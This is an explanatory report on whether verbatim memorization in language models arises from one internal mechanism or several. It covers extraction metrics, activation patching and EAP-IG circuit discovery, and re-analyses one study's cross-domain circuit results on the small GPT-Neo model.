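# Is memorization in language models one mechanism or several?

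## What is memorization in a language model, and what would one mechanism for it be?

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it computes, until it predicts the next words well. The text it produces is usually new, but sometimes it reproduces a passage of its training text word for word, such as a software licence, a famous speech or a stranger's email signature. Researchers call this memorization. It raises privacy and copyright concerns, and it also gives people studying how these networks work internally an unusually well-defined behaviour to examine, because the output either matches the training text or does not.

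Researchers don't yet know whether all such cases arise in the same way inside the network. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) suggested in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* that different kinds of text, such as code, email and web pages, may trigger distinct mechanisms that are all called memorization because their outputs look alike. That suggestion is hard to judge without a definition of memorization and some idea of what would count as a single mechanism for it.

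### Measuring memorization

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. In the data used in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022), 50 tokens come to about 25 words. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a decoding rule picks the next token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable one, so the same prompt leads to the same continuation. It is the usual choice in memorization research, according to *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024).

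The standard definition of memorization comes from Carlini and colleagues, who call a string extractable with k tokens of context if it directly follows some k-token prompt in the training data and the model, given that prompt, produces exactly that string under greedy decoding. For example, if the training data include "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model continues "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context. Carlini and colleagues required a match of 50 tokens after prompts of up to 450 tokens, while *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) used 32 tokens of prompt and 32 of continuation.

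Many passages come out nearly right, and for these Biderman and colleagues used a memorization score:

score = (positions at which the generated token equals the training token) / (length of the continuation)

In one of their invented examples, the prompt is "The patient name is". The true continuation is "Jane Doe and she lives in the United States." and the model writes "John Doe and he lives in the United Kingdom." Counting the full stop, seven of the ten tokens match, so the score is 0.7. A score of 1 means the passage is extractable. Tokens are compared position by position, so one extra word can lower the score a lot. In another example, the true text is "Billy Bob. They are on trial for tax fraud" and the model writes "Billy Bob. Are they really on trial for tax". Both contain "on trial for tax", but the score is only 0.3 because the extra word "really" pushes that phrase one place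 to the right.

The result of an exact-match test can also vary between runs. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) reran the same models on passages from a published list of memorized text. Between 10 and 20% failed the 32-token test, which a single mismatched token is enough to fail. Most individual tokens still matched, and small numerical differences in hardware and software probably caused the failures.

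A more serious difficulty is that a model can sometimes complete a passage it never stored. Carlini and colleagues gave passages from one training collection to GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on different data. GPT-2 still completed about 6% of them exactly, against 40% for a model of similar size trained on the collection. Both figures are high because the sample over-represented heavily repeated text. GPT-2's correct completions were mostly repeated tokens, stock phrases and number sequences such as "17, 18, 19", which any competent model can continue.

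An exact match with training text is good evidence of memorization only when the match is long, because a model can also reproduce short passages that are merely predictable. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) describes exact greedy reproduction of known training text as widely accepted evidence of memorization. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often such reproduction occurs without memorization. They tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after that data ended, which it cannot have memorized. With 10-token continuations, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages, but the test's false-positive rate was 1.84%, so predictability could account for roughly a quarter of the apparent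 memorization. With 50-token continuations, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%.

The opposite error also occurs, because text can strongly affect the weights without being reproduced in the output. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a later book by the same author that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had not seen. For passages covering 68.5% of the older novel, the model gave the true continuation a higher probability than it gave any comparable passage of the newer one. Yet only 12.3% of the older novel would almost certainly appear verbatim within 100,000 attempts. Cooper and colleagues call the whole 68.5% memorized. From here on, this report uses the word more narrowly, to mean reproducing training text word for word when prompted with the text that preceded it.

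### Why so much of the evidence comes from one dataset

Researchers can check an output against the training text only if they have that text, and most developers keep theirs private. For this reason, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, had to leave out Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama, three of the best-known families of downloadable models. The choice was even narrower in 2023, when Biderman and colleagues knew of only three publicly available families that came in a range of sizes and had fully public training data: GPT-Neo, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT. All three were trained on the same collection, the Pile.

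*The Pile* (2021) introduced a dataset of the same name, which contains 825 GiB of English-language text from 22 sources, including Wikipedia, code from GitHub, emails from the energy company Enron and web pages from Common Crawl. In research on these models, a "domain" is usually the label for one of these sources. The label records where a passage came from, which is not always a good guide to what sort of text it is.

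Pythia's models also all saw the data in the same published order, and its makers saved copies of each model at many points in training. *Pythia* (2023) used this to test whether a passage's place in that order affects its chance of being memorized. Researchers who study a network's internals often choose an even simpler model. Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, chose the smallest GPT-Neo, with 125 million weights, because it memorizes plenty of text and is still small enough to examine component by component. Lasy and colleagues then used the same model to compare results.

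Some of the most detailed evidence, however, comes from a model that is very small by current standards. Chen and colleagues extended the evidence to 20 models from six families, the largest with 32 billion weights, but they studied whole attention heads rather than the finer connections between components.

### Heads, circuits and patching

All these models are transformers. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position and passes it up through a stack of layers. Every component reads from the stream and adds its output back into it. The two main kinds of component are attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which transform the numbers at each position separately. The small GPT-Neo has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers.

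A component can use the outputs of earlier ones, so researchers can draw the whole network as a graph, with heads and MLP layers as nodes and the connections between them as edges. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in the graph of GPT-2 small. A circuit is a small part of such a graph that reproduces most of the model's performance on some task. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, stress that this is a working definition and that the circuit a researcher finds depends on how they draw the graph, choose the edges and score the result. A mechanism is the computation itself, and more than one circuit may describe it.

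Researchers usually find circuits by patching, which means replacing an activation (the output of some component) in one run of the model with the activation from a run on different input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a simple case. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" but overwrites one component's output with the saved one. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that component carries something that depends on the landmark.

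Patching works in two directions. One prompt, the clean one, brings out the behaviour of interest, and the other, the corrupted one, does not. Putting corrupted activations into the clean run shows which parts the behaviour needs. Putting clean activations into the corrupted run shows which parts are enough to bring it back. Applied to memorization, this gives a removal test, which tries to stop a model that is reciting, and an induction test, which tries to make it recite where it otherwise would not. (Induction here has nothing to do with "induction heads", a type of attention head that copies repeated patterns.)

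The two tests should often disagree, because when a behaviour needs several things at once, removing one of them breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together by promoting "Prize". Corrupting the head's output makes the completion fail. But restoring only the head's output in a run on random words doesn't produce "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing.

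The pattern reverses when parts can back each other up. If either of two heads can do the job alone, corrupting one changes nothing because the other still works, while restoring either one is enough to recover the behavior. Different results from the removal and induction tests may therefore reflect how the parts of a single mechanism fit together, and are not enough by themselves to show that there are several mechanisms.

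To find out how good a circuit is, Hanna and colleagues run the model on clean inputs while feeding corrupted activations through every edge outside the circuit. They then put the result on a common scale:

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

Here m is the circuit's performance, b is the full model's performance on clean inputs and b′ is its performance on corrupted ones. Suppose the full model ranks the memorized token first in 90% of clean cases and 10% of corrupted cases, and the circuit does so in 82%. The circuit's faithfulness is then (82 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 0.9. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that contain 1 to 2% of the edges and recover at least 85% of performance. However, the score does not show how large the effect is. If the full model ranked the token first in 12% of clean cases and 10% of corrupted ones, a faithfulness of 0.9 would mean a gain of less than two percentage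 points.

The other common number is Jaccard overlap, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of items in at least one of them. Say a model has 100 heads, and a researcher lists the 20 that matter most for memorized code and the 20 that matter most for memorized email. If 10 heads are on both lists, the overlap is 10/30, or 33%. This is well above chance, though it may look low for lists that share half their members. Two random lists of 20 would share four heads on average, for an overlap of 4/36, or about 11%. Chen and colleagues report the same random baseline for the top fifth of heads in real models.

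Overlap measures how many parts two circuits share, but not what those parts do. Hanna and colleagues found that two methods could produce circuits with similarly high overlap with a known circuit, even though one method's circuits were more faithful, meaning that they reproduced the model's behaviour better. They concluded that measuring overlap can't replace measuring faithfulness.

### What is stored and what retrieves it

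Stoehr and colleagues point out that if a model can recite a passage, the passage must be represented somewhere in its weights. A model that can recite both "The Raven" and a software licence holds something for the poem that it does not hold for the licence. This is the stored content, and the procedure is whatever the network does with a prompt to retrieve it. The content can differ for every passage while the procedure stays the same, just as a telephone directory lists different numbers that people look up in the same way.

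"One mechanism" can only refer to a shared procedure, because what is stored must differ somewhere between any two passages. If reciting one passage depends on certain weights and reciting another does not, this alone is no evidence of two mechanisms. The same would be true of any pair of passages, including two from the same Wikipedia article.

A language model can store text that a given prompt fails to retrieve. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) reports that GPT-2, given the prompt "3.14159", continues with the first 25 digits of pi under greedy decoding. Given "pi is 3.14159", it continues correctly for 799 digits. The weights are the same in both cases, so the later digits were stored even when the first prompt didn't retrieve them. Lasy and colleagues propose a similar division for memorization generally. They hypothesize that a compact "trigger" circuit controls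 when the model uses memorized content and is easy to disrupt, while the content itself is spread through the model and is much harder to change. They offer this hypothesis to explain why their results differ from those of Stoehr and colleagues.

Patching finds what differs between two prompts, so it can separate content from procedure only if the researcher chooses the prompts with that in mind. In Heimersheim and Nanda's Colosseum example, swapping in activations from "The Louvre is in" picks out the parts of the model that process the landmark and recall information about it. Swapping in activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence picks out the parts that represent the language, but may miss those that recall facts, because both runs may use them. When one prompt leads into a memorized passage and the other does not, the difference can include both the passage's particular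 words and the process of retrieving them.

Whether memorization counts as one mechanism also depends on the level of detail. A useful description says which heads and MLP layers take part, what each contributes and in what order, but leaves out the particular words. For example, an early head might pick out the rare words in the prompt, and later layers might use them to supply the next token. This description is worth testing because it could be true of Wikipedia and false of code. A coarser description, such as "the model predicts the next token from the text so far", fits everything a language model does, while a weight-by-weight description gives every passage its own mechanism, so neither helps decide whether memorization is one mechanism or several.

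### Four possible answers

At that level of detail there are four answers worth keeping apart.

The simplest hypothesis is that one mechanism serves all memorized text. The most suggestive early lead is a single attention head, head 2 in layer 1 of the small GPT-Neo model. Stoehr and colleagues found that this head attends mainly to rare, distinctive tokens and is especially involved in memorization. This is only a lead, because they studied one model and, in the same experiments, found memorization spread across many layers and components.

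Lasy and colleagues raised the rival possibility that each domain, such as code, email or web pages, has its own memorization mechanism.

There may instead be several mechanisms, each handling a certain kind of passage in whatever domain it occurs. Domains would then differ only in how much of each kind they contain. One proposal separates true recall from guesses, which a model can largely work out from the prompt. Eichin and colleagues instead sort passages by the number of copies in the training data. They find that the rest of the training data keeps pushing the model away from passages with more than five copies, but hardly affects those with five or fewer. This is a difference in how the weights acquire and retain passages, and it leaves open whether the model also retrieves them differently.

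Finally, memorization may have no dedicated mechanism. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that verbatim memorization is entangled with general language modelling. On this view, a memorized passage is one where ordinary next-token prediction happens to be correct many times in a row.

The answers predict different things:

| Answer | A circuit found on one domain, tried on another | Passages within one domain | Disabling the parts involved |
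|---|---|---|---|
| One shared mechanism | Works about as well | All respond alike | Stops memorization in every domain and does little harm to ordinary text |
| One mechanism per domain | Fails | All respond alike | Stops memorization in that domain only |
| Several mechanisms, mixed | Works in part, depending on the mix | Fall into groups that recur in other domains | Stops one kind of passage, in every domain |
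| No dedicated mechanism | Does as well or as badly as a circuit for ordinary text | Shade into text that is merely predictable | Damages ordinary text too |

A real network could combine these pure cases. It might use the same early heads for everything and different later heads for code and for prose.

Some of the answers are also harder to tell apart than the table suggests. Circuit-finding methods will return a circuit for almost any behaviour the model performs reliably, so finding a "memorization circuit" does not count against the view that there is no dedicated mechanism. Poor transfer between domains would not refute that view either, since a model may well handle ordinary code and ordinary email with different parts. A circuit that matters for memorized text but not for other text from the same domain would count against the view.

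The easiest mistake is to take a mixture for a set of domain mechanisms. Imagine two mechanisms, one for passages of type X and one for passages of type Y. In domain A, 80% of the memorized passages are of type X and 20% of type Y. In domain B the shares are reversed. A researcher who knows nothing of the types looks for a circuit on domain A and, since X dominates there, finds one that recovers 90% of the X passages and 10% of the Y passages. Its scores are:

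- on domain A: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%
- on domain B: 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%

By the same reasoning, a circuit found on domain B would favour Y and score 74% on B and 26% on A. Both domains use the same two mechanisms, but someone who saw only the two circuits' four scores would conclude that the domains have separate ones.

More generally, if a share p of a domain's passages is of type X, the circuit from domain A scores 10% + 80% × p. A domain with an even split would give 50%. Two domains with the same mix would give the same score, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that there is only one mechanism. In this example, the transfer score measures how similar the domains are in composition, not how many mechanisms there are.

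Real domains could easily be mixed in this way. Eichin and colleagues left code out of their study because they found that samples of it often contained boilerplate. A licence notice at the top of a source file, for example, is labelled "GitHub" but written in English.

Researchers can avoid this problem by sorting the passages by type before scoring them. In the example, the circuit from domain A recovers 90% of X and 10% of Y in both domains, so the difference between the domains disappears. If each domain had its own mechanism, the circuit would still recover X passages from domain A but not X passages from domain B. However, researchers have to know which types to sort by, and source labels do not identify them.

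## Where does the claim of domain-specific mechanisms come from, and do its numbers support it?

The suggestion that code, email and web pages each trigger their own memorization mechanism comes from one experiment. In work presented at a 2025 workshop on memorization, Lasy and colleagues found circuits on Wikipedia passages and tested them on three other parts of the Pile. In every domain the circuits could stop the model from producing memorized tokens, but they were much worse at making it produce them. Lasy and colleagues took this difference to hint that domains may have separate mechanisms.

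The numbers give little support to the claim of domain-specific mechanisms. The larger of the two circuits falls well short on Wikipedia, where it was found, and does only somewhat worse in other domains. The success at stopping the model from producing memorized tokens is also weak evidence for a shared mechanism, since general damage to the model would have much the same effect.

### How a memorized passage becomes a test on one token

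Lasy and colleagues took the Wikipedia part of the Pile, about 16 million passages of 100 tokens, and gave the small GPT-Neo the first 50 tokens of each. The model reproduced the next 50 exactly in 4,047 cases, roughly one in 4,000.

Patching needs a contrast, which a passage that the model simply recites does not provide. To find the point where each recitation breaks down, the researchers repeatedly cut tokens off the end of the prompt and let the model continue, until the continuation stopped resembling the training text. They measured resemblance with BLEU, a score between 0 and 1 based on the short word sequences two texts share, and set the threshold at 0.3. BLEU penalizes an extra or missing word less than the position-by-position memorization score does.

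One of their examples is an entry on Franz Beckert, who competed at the 1936 Summer Olympics. In the training text, the reference section and the category "1907 births" come next. Given the shortened prompt, the model instead writes that Beckert was born in Berlin, which gets a BLEU score of 0.02.

A shortened prompt therefore ends where the model's own choice of next token differs from the memorized one. All the later measurements concern a single token, either at that point or just after it. When Lasy and colleagues write about inducing memorization, they mean that one memorized token becomes the model's first choice. This is much easier to meet than the requirement of 50 exact tokens that put the passage on the list.

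### Two kinds of prompt pair

They built two datasets from these forks. In the first, called Memorization Decision, the clean prompt stops at the fork. One such prompt ends "is a South Korean fencer". The training text continues with a full stop, but the model predicts "who". The corrupted prompt comes from a passage that the model has not memorized, but after which it predicts the same token that continues the training text of the clean prompt. Here that passage is about a different athlete and ends "is a South Korean sprinter", and the model predicts a full stop. To keep the pairs similar, they chose the corrupted prompt whose representation inside the model was closest to that of the clean prompt.

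The prompts in the second dataset, Branch Comparison, extend one token past the fork. The clean prompt includes the memorized token, as in "Fazalur Rehman (born …) is a Pakistani field", and the model continues with "hockey", as the training text does. The corrupted prompt replaces that token with the model's own prediction, as in "is a Pakistani politician", and the model continues with "who".

The usual names for the two directions of patching are confusing here. Noising always means putting corrupted activations into the clean run, and denoising means the reverse. But noising pushes the model towards the memorized token in Memorization Decision and away from it in Branch Comparison. It is easier to describe each test by its effect:

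| Dataset | Prompt the model runs on | Activations come from | Effect if the patch works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization Decision | "… South Korean fencer" | "… South Korean sprinter" | The memorized full stop overtakes "who" |
| Memorization Decision | "… South Korean sprinter" | "… South Korean fencer" | "who" gains at the expense of the full stop |
| Branch Comparison (removal test) | "… Pakistani field" | "… Pakistani politician" | "hockey" gives way to "who" |
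| Branch Comparison (induction test) | "… Pakistani politician" | "… Pakistani field" | "who" gives way to "hockey" |

Both designs leave room for explanations that have little to do with memorization. In a Memorization Decision pair, the model isn't reciting in either run at the position that matters. On the fencer prompt it is departing from the training text, and it never memorized the sprinter passage. The patch carries over whatever makes a full stop likely after "sprinter", which may or may not be what keeps the model reciting memorized text in other cases.

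In a Branch Comparison pair, only the last token differs. A circuit can pass the removal test by carrying that token's identity to the rest of the network. If the model loses the information that the token was "field", it will stop predicting "hockey" whether or not it memorized the passage. "Hockey" is also an easy guess after "Pakistani field". All four memorized passages in Lasy and colleagues' table of examples are short biographies of sportspeople, and Wikipedia has many of these with nearly identical wording.

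### How EAP-IG scores the connections

Judging by the percentages in Lasy and colleagues' tables, the small GPT-Neo has about 32,500 edges, roughly as many as GPT-2 small. Patching them one at a time would take a separate run for each edge on each pair of prompts. Lasy and colleagues instead used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which estimates the effects of all the patches from a few runs. Hanna and colleagues developed EAP-IG from a simpler method, edge attribution patching (EAP).

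EAP uses gradients. A gradient measures how much some quantity would change if an activation changed very slightly. For an edge from component u to component v, EAP multiplies this sensitivity by the distance that u's output moves between the two prompts:

EAP score = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∂L/∂zᵥ

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, L is the quantity the researcher wants to explain, and ∂L/∂zᵥ is the gradient of L with respect to v's input on the clean prompt.

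EAP fails where L is flat. Suppose L = min(a, 1), where a is an activation, so L rises until a reaches 1 and then stays level. If a is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching changes L from 1 to 0. But the gradient at a = 3 is zero, so EAP scores the edge as irrelevant.

EAP-IG avoids this by taking the gradient at several points between the two prompts:

1. Run the model on both prompts and record every component's output.
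2. Make m blends of the two prompts. Words can't be blended, so the method mixes their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the network's input. With m = 5, the value that Lasy and colleagues used, the blends are 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% clean.
3. Run each blend and compute the gradient of L with respect to v's input.
4. Average the gradients and multiply by the change in u's output.

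The whole formula is

EAP-IG score = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)) / ∂zᵥ, for k = 1 to m

where z and z′ without a subscript are the embeddings of the two prompts. In the example, if a moves in step with the blend, its five values are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at the first and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.2 and the score is −3 × 0.2 = −0.6. The true change is −1. The estimate is rough, but the edge no longer looks irrelevant.

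Once every edge had a score, Lasy and colleagues used a binary search to find the fewest edges that reached 85% faithfulness.

EAP-IG was a reasonable choice. In *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, EAP-IG with paired prompts scored higher than plain EAP with averaged activations on every listed combination of model and task. But it is still an approximation, as Lasy and colleagues say in their limitations. In one of Hanna and colleagues' six tasks, the model must name the recipient in sentences such as "John gave a bottle of milk to". When scored by the difference between two names, EAP-IG circuits for this task levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from direct patching quickly passed 0.8. Makou and colleagues also found that repeated searches can return different circuits for the same task.

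### The circuits, and what they had to do to qualify

The search returned some very small circuits, but their size depended on what Lasy and colleagues required them to do. Several of the scores use logits, the raw numbers that a model assigns to tokens and then converts into probabilities.

| What the patch had to achieve | Edges | Share of all edges | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization Decision: raise the memorized token relative to the model's usual choice | 141 | 0.43% | 0.95 |
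| Memorization Decision: raise the memorized token's own logit | 1,923 | 5.92% | 0.89 |
| Branch Comparison: push the memorized token out of first place | 14 | 0.04% | 0.98 |
| Branch Comparison: push the alternative token out of first place | 14 | 0.04% | 1.00 |
| Branch Comparison: raise the memorized token's own logit | 141 | 0.43% | 0.95 |

The two circuits are different but both happen to have 141 edges. From here on, "the 141-edge circuit" means the one from Memorization Decision unless otherwise noted.

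The compact Memorization Decision circuit only had to change the gap between two tokens' logits, and lowering the competing token's logit can close that gap. When the memorized token's own logit had to rise, the smallest circuit was almost 14 times as large. Lasy and colleagues treated circuits with at least 5% of the edges as noise and did not examine them further.

The test for the 14-edge circuit was even easier to pass. The induction test counted the circuit as a success if "who" was no longer ranked first, whether or not "hockey" replaced it. Almost any damage to the model can cause that. Lasy and colleagues were sceptical of such a tiny circuit and ran several checks. In one, random sets of edges scored close to zero. This shows that not just any 14 edges would work, but it is a weak control, because 14 edges drawn at random from about 32,500 will seldom include one that the model depends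 on.

### Transfer between the two tasks

Lasy and colleagues next tried each task's circuits on the other task. The 141-edge circuit did very well on the removal test. With corrupted activations in its edges, the memorized token ranked first in 12.9% of cases, down from 97.4%. The level with everything corrupted was 13.3%. (It isn't zero because in at least a tenth of the pairs the memorized token and the alternative are the same token.)

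The results were poorer in the other direction. On Memorization Decision, the memorized token's logit starts 1.36 below that of the model's usual choice, and full corruption raises it to 4.32 above. The 14-edge circuit raised it to 0.98 above, a faithfulness of 0.41, and the 141-edge circuit from Branch Comparison raised it to 2.77 above, a faithfulness of 0.73. Lasy and colleagues concluded that circuits that can start memorization can also keep it going, but not the other way round.

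The logits behind the 0.41 show that the 14-edge patch lowered the memorized token's logit instead of raising it, from 11.66 to 8.68. The gap closed only because the usual choice's logit fell further, from 13.02 to 7.70. The average log-probability of the usual choice dropped from −5.55 to −21.82, and the memorized token's logit ended up less than one unit higher than the usual choice's, so the patched model gave practically no probability to either. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this problem with logit differences. A patch that damages the model indiscriminately lowers the logit of its top-ranked token, and the difference then improves as if the patch had promoted the other token.

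The 14-edge circuit did even worse when used to restore the usual choice. The token's logit ended at 8.06, below the 9.4 it has without patching. The faithfulness formula gives −0.37 for this result, but the published table lists 0.38.

The scoring may also partly explain the one-way transfer. The 141-edge circuit scored perfectly on a test that only required a token to lose first place, while the Branch Comparison circuits had to raise one token relative to another. When the 141-edge circuit has to bring the memorized token back to first place, it gets about two thirds of the way, as calculated below. That is not far from the 0.73 in the other direction, though the two figures are in different units.

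### Replacing activations with zeros and averages

Lasy and colleagues also tried replacing the circuits' activations with zeros, or with averages over many prompts, instead of activations from the paired prompt, and the circuits did badly. On Memorization Decision, the gap between the two tokens was about 2.3 with averages and about 1 with zeros, compared with 4.1 with the paired prompt and a target of 4.32. On Branch Comparison, the memorized token ranked first in at most 0.05% of cases after the removal test, and the alternative ranked first in at most 0.15% after the induction test.

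This doesn't prove that the circuits are wrong. A model rarely if ever produces all-zero activations in normal use, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to treat zero as a neutral value. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, argue that the choice of values used to replace activations partly defines the task. Replacing activations with their averages over similar prompts removes only what varies between those prompts, while replacing them with zeros removes everything. A well-known circuit for the "John gave a bottle of milk to" task scored 87% in its original evaluation, but Miller and colleagues got scores above 100% or below 0% with other reasonable-looking choices.

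The near-zero accuracies still suggest that the 14 edges carry something the model also needs for ordinary prediction, and the identity of the last token is an obvious candidate. If the replacement had only switched memorization off, the memorized token should have ranked first about 13% of the time, as it does on corrupted prompts.

### The induction test across domains

The evidence for domain-specific mechanisms comes from running the 14-edge and 141-edge circuits on Branch Comparison pairs from GitHub code, Enron emails and Common Crawl web pages. Lasy and colleagues highlighted the 14-edge circuit's result on Common Crawl, where it raised accuracy (the share of cases in which the memorized token ranks first) from 5.2% to only 23.8%. As "one hypothesis" for this result, they suggested "different datasets likely triggering distinct mechanisms that we collectively identify as memorization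 behavior". In their conclusion, they wrote only that different domains "may trigger distinct mechanisms".

Raw accuracies are hard to compare across domains because the unpatched model's accuracy differs between them. The faithfulness scores for the induction test don't help much either, since they measure how far the alternative token falls. On Wikipedia, the 141-edge circuit has a faithfulness of 0.99 on this test, yet the memorized token ranks first in only 68.9% of cases.

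A better measure applies the faithfulness formula to the memorized token's own accuracy, which gives the share that the patch brings back:

share recovered = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same scale for both directions of patching. We calculated the shares in the table from Lasy and colleagues' accuracies. For example, the share for the 141-edge circuit on Wikipedia is (68.87 − 13.26) / (97.35 − 13.26), or 66%.

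| How often the memorized token ranks first | Wikipedia | GitHub | Enron email | Common Crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompts, no patch | 97.4% | 77.6% | 86.4% | 90.5% |
| Corrupted prompts, no patch | 13.3% | 9.9% | 19.6% | 5.2% |
| Corrupted prompts, 141-edge patch | 68.9% | 50.0% | 51.5% | 47.4% |
| **Share recovered, 141 edges** | **66%** | **59%** | **48%** | **49%** |
| Corrupted prompts, 14-edge patch | not reported | 31.5% | 22.8% | 23.8% |
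| **Share recovered, 14 edges** | **not reported** | **32%** | **5%** | **22%** |

The 141-edge circuit misses 34% of the effect on Wikipedia itself and between 41% and 52% on the other domains, so the shortfall on Wikipedia is at least about two thirds as large as on any other domain. On this measure, the circuit would not meet Lasy and colleagues' 85% threshold even on Wikipedia.

The remaining drop of 7 points for GitHub and 17 or 18 for email and web pages could be real, but the tables contain no margins of error. The order is also odd if mechanisms are domain-specific, because code looks least like an encyclopedia yet has the smallest drop from Wikipedia. These figures could come from one shared mechanism that the circuit captures incompletely, or from a few mechanisms that all domains use in different proportions. If each domain had a fully separate mechanism, a Wikipedia circuit should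 recover almost nothing in other domains, but this one recovers about half.

The 14-edge circuit does far worse, especially on email, but without its Wikipedia figure we can't tell whether the change of domain is the reason. It may well be just as weak on Wikipedia, because Lasy and colleagues selected it for pushing the alternative token out of first place, not for bringing the memorized one back. They selected the 141-edge Branch Comparison circuit on a different task, which did require raising the memorized token. That circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.95 on Wikipedia, but it does not appear in the cross-domain table.

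Neither does the larger 332-edge circuit from Memorization Decision. On Wikipedia, it raises accuracy on the memorized token to 88%, a recovery of 89%. Since the 191 additional edges made up most of the shortfall on Wikipedia, they might have done the same for email and web pages.

### What the removal test removes

In the removal test, both circuits did almost equally well in every domain. Removing the 14-edge circuit cut accuracy on the memorized token to 10.2% on GitHub, 20.5% on email and 4.5% on Common Crawl, each within about a point of the fully corrupted level. This looks like good evidence that the domains share at least part of a mechanism.

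On corrupted Common Crawl prompts, the model ranks the alternative token first in 82.3% of cases. If the patch had moved the model from the memorized path to its ordinary one, the alternative should have ranked first nearly as often, but it did so in 18.0% of cases. In more than three quarters of cases, the top-ranked token was neither the memorized token nor the alternative. Lasy and colleagues suggest that removal may work "by simply promoting alternative tokens", but on Common Crawl the 14-edge patch mostly did not promote the one alternative they tracked.

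On email, the same patch raised the alternative to 60.4%, compared with 79.6% in the corrupted run, so the damage varies. Another sign of damage on email is that the 141-edge circuit pushed the memorized token down to 3.3%, well below the 19.6% that remains when the whole prompt is corrupted.

The next table gives the results of the same calculation, also this report's own, for both tokens and both tests. A value of 100% means that patching the 141-edge circuit moved a token's accuracy all the way from its level in one unpatched run to its level in the other.

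| 141-edge circuit | Wikipedia | GitHub | Enron email | Common Crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal test: memorized token driven out | 100% | 101% | 124% | 100% |
| Removal test: alternative token brought in | 60% | 63% | 62% | 51% |
| Induction test: alternative token driven out | 99% | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Induction test: memorized token brought in | 66% | 59% | 48% | 49% |

In both tests, displacing the most likely token succeeds almost every time, while making a particular token replace it succeeds about half to two thirds of the time. It makes little difference which of the two tokens is the memorized one. The contrast Lasy and colleagues describe, between prevention that transfers and induction that doesn't, therefore comes mostly from measuring the two differently. They judged prevention by whether the original token was displaced, and induction by whether the intended token replaced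 it.

A small difference remains. The memorized token comes back less often on email and Common Crawl than on Wikipedia, while results for the alternative drop only on Common Crawl. This part of the data best fits the domain hypothesis, and it amounts to an 18-point drop on one dataset.

### Why it is easier to break a prediction than to produce one

Any behaviour that needs several parts at once would show some of this lopsidedness, as in the "Nobel Peace Prize" example. A circuit with most but not all of those parts can look perfect in a removal test and do nothing in an induction test. The 66% on Wikipedia suggests that the 141-edge circuit has enough of the right edges that removing them breaks the prediction, but too few to rebuild it every time.

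Measuring accuracy makes the difference larger, because a memorized token counts as correct only if it scores higher than all of the tens of thousands of other tokens. A patch that adds random disturbance will often make a correct token incorrect, but hardly ever make an incorrect token correct. Accuracy also hides partial success, because a token that rises from thousandth place to second still counts as a failure. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous measures such as logit differences for exploratory work, along with a check on each token's own logit.

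The choice of prompts also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda note that removal-type patching tends to be very sensitive and restoration-type patching rather insensitive, and that using prompt pairs with only a few differences reduces this problem. Branch Comparison pairs have only a few differences, while Memorization Decision pairs differ in the name, the sport and much else.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) recommends running both kinds of test before calling a set of components the mechanism for a behaviour, since components can be sufficient without being necessary. Lasy and colleagues ran both, which many circuit studies do not. But to find out whether domains differ, one has to compare results from the same test across domains, such as induction on Wikipedia with induction on email, rather than removal with induction within one domain.

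### A small trigger and a large store

Lasy and colleagues also used their hypothesis of a compact trigger and a widely spread store to reconcile two findings. They could stop a model from reproducing memorized text by patching a few edges, whereas Stoehr and colleagues had found memorized passages harder to disturb than other text. If the hypothesis is right, safeguards should target triggers rather than the stored text.

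The hypothesis would allow a single trigger to serve every domain, but the experiments don't test it. The circuit identified with the trigger comes from Memorization Decision, where neither prompt leads into a recitation at the patched position. The experiments also did not include a search for the store.

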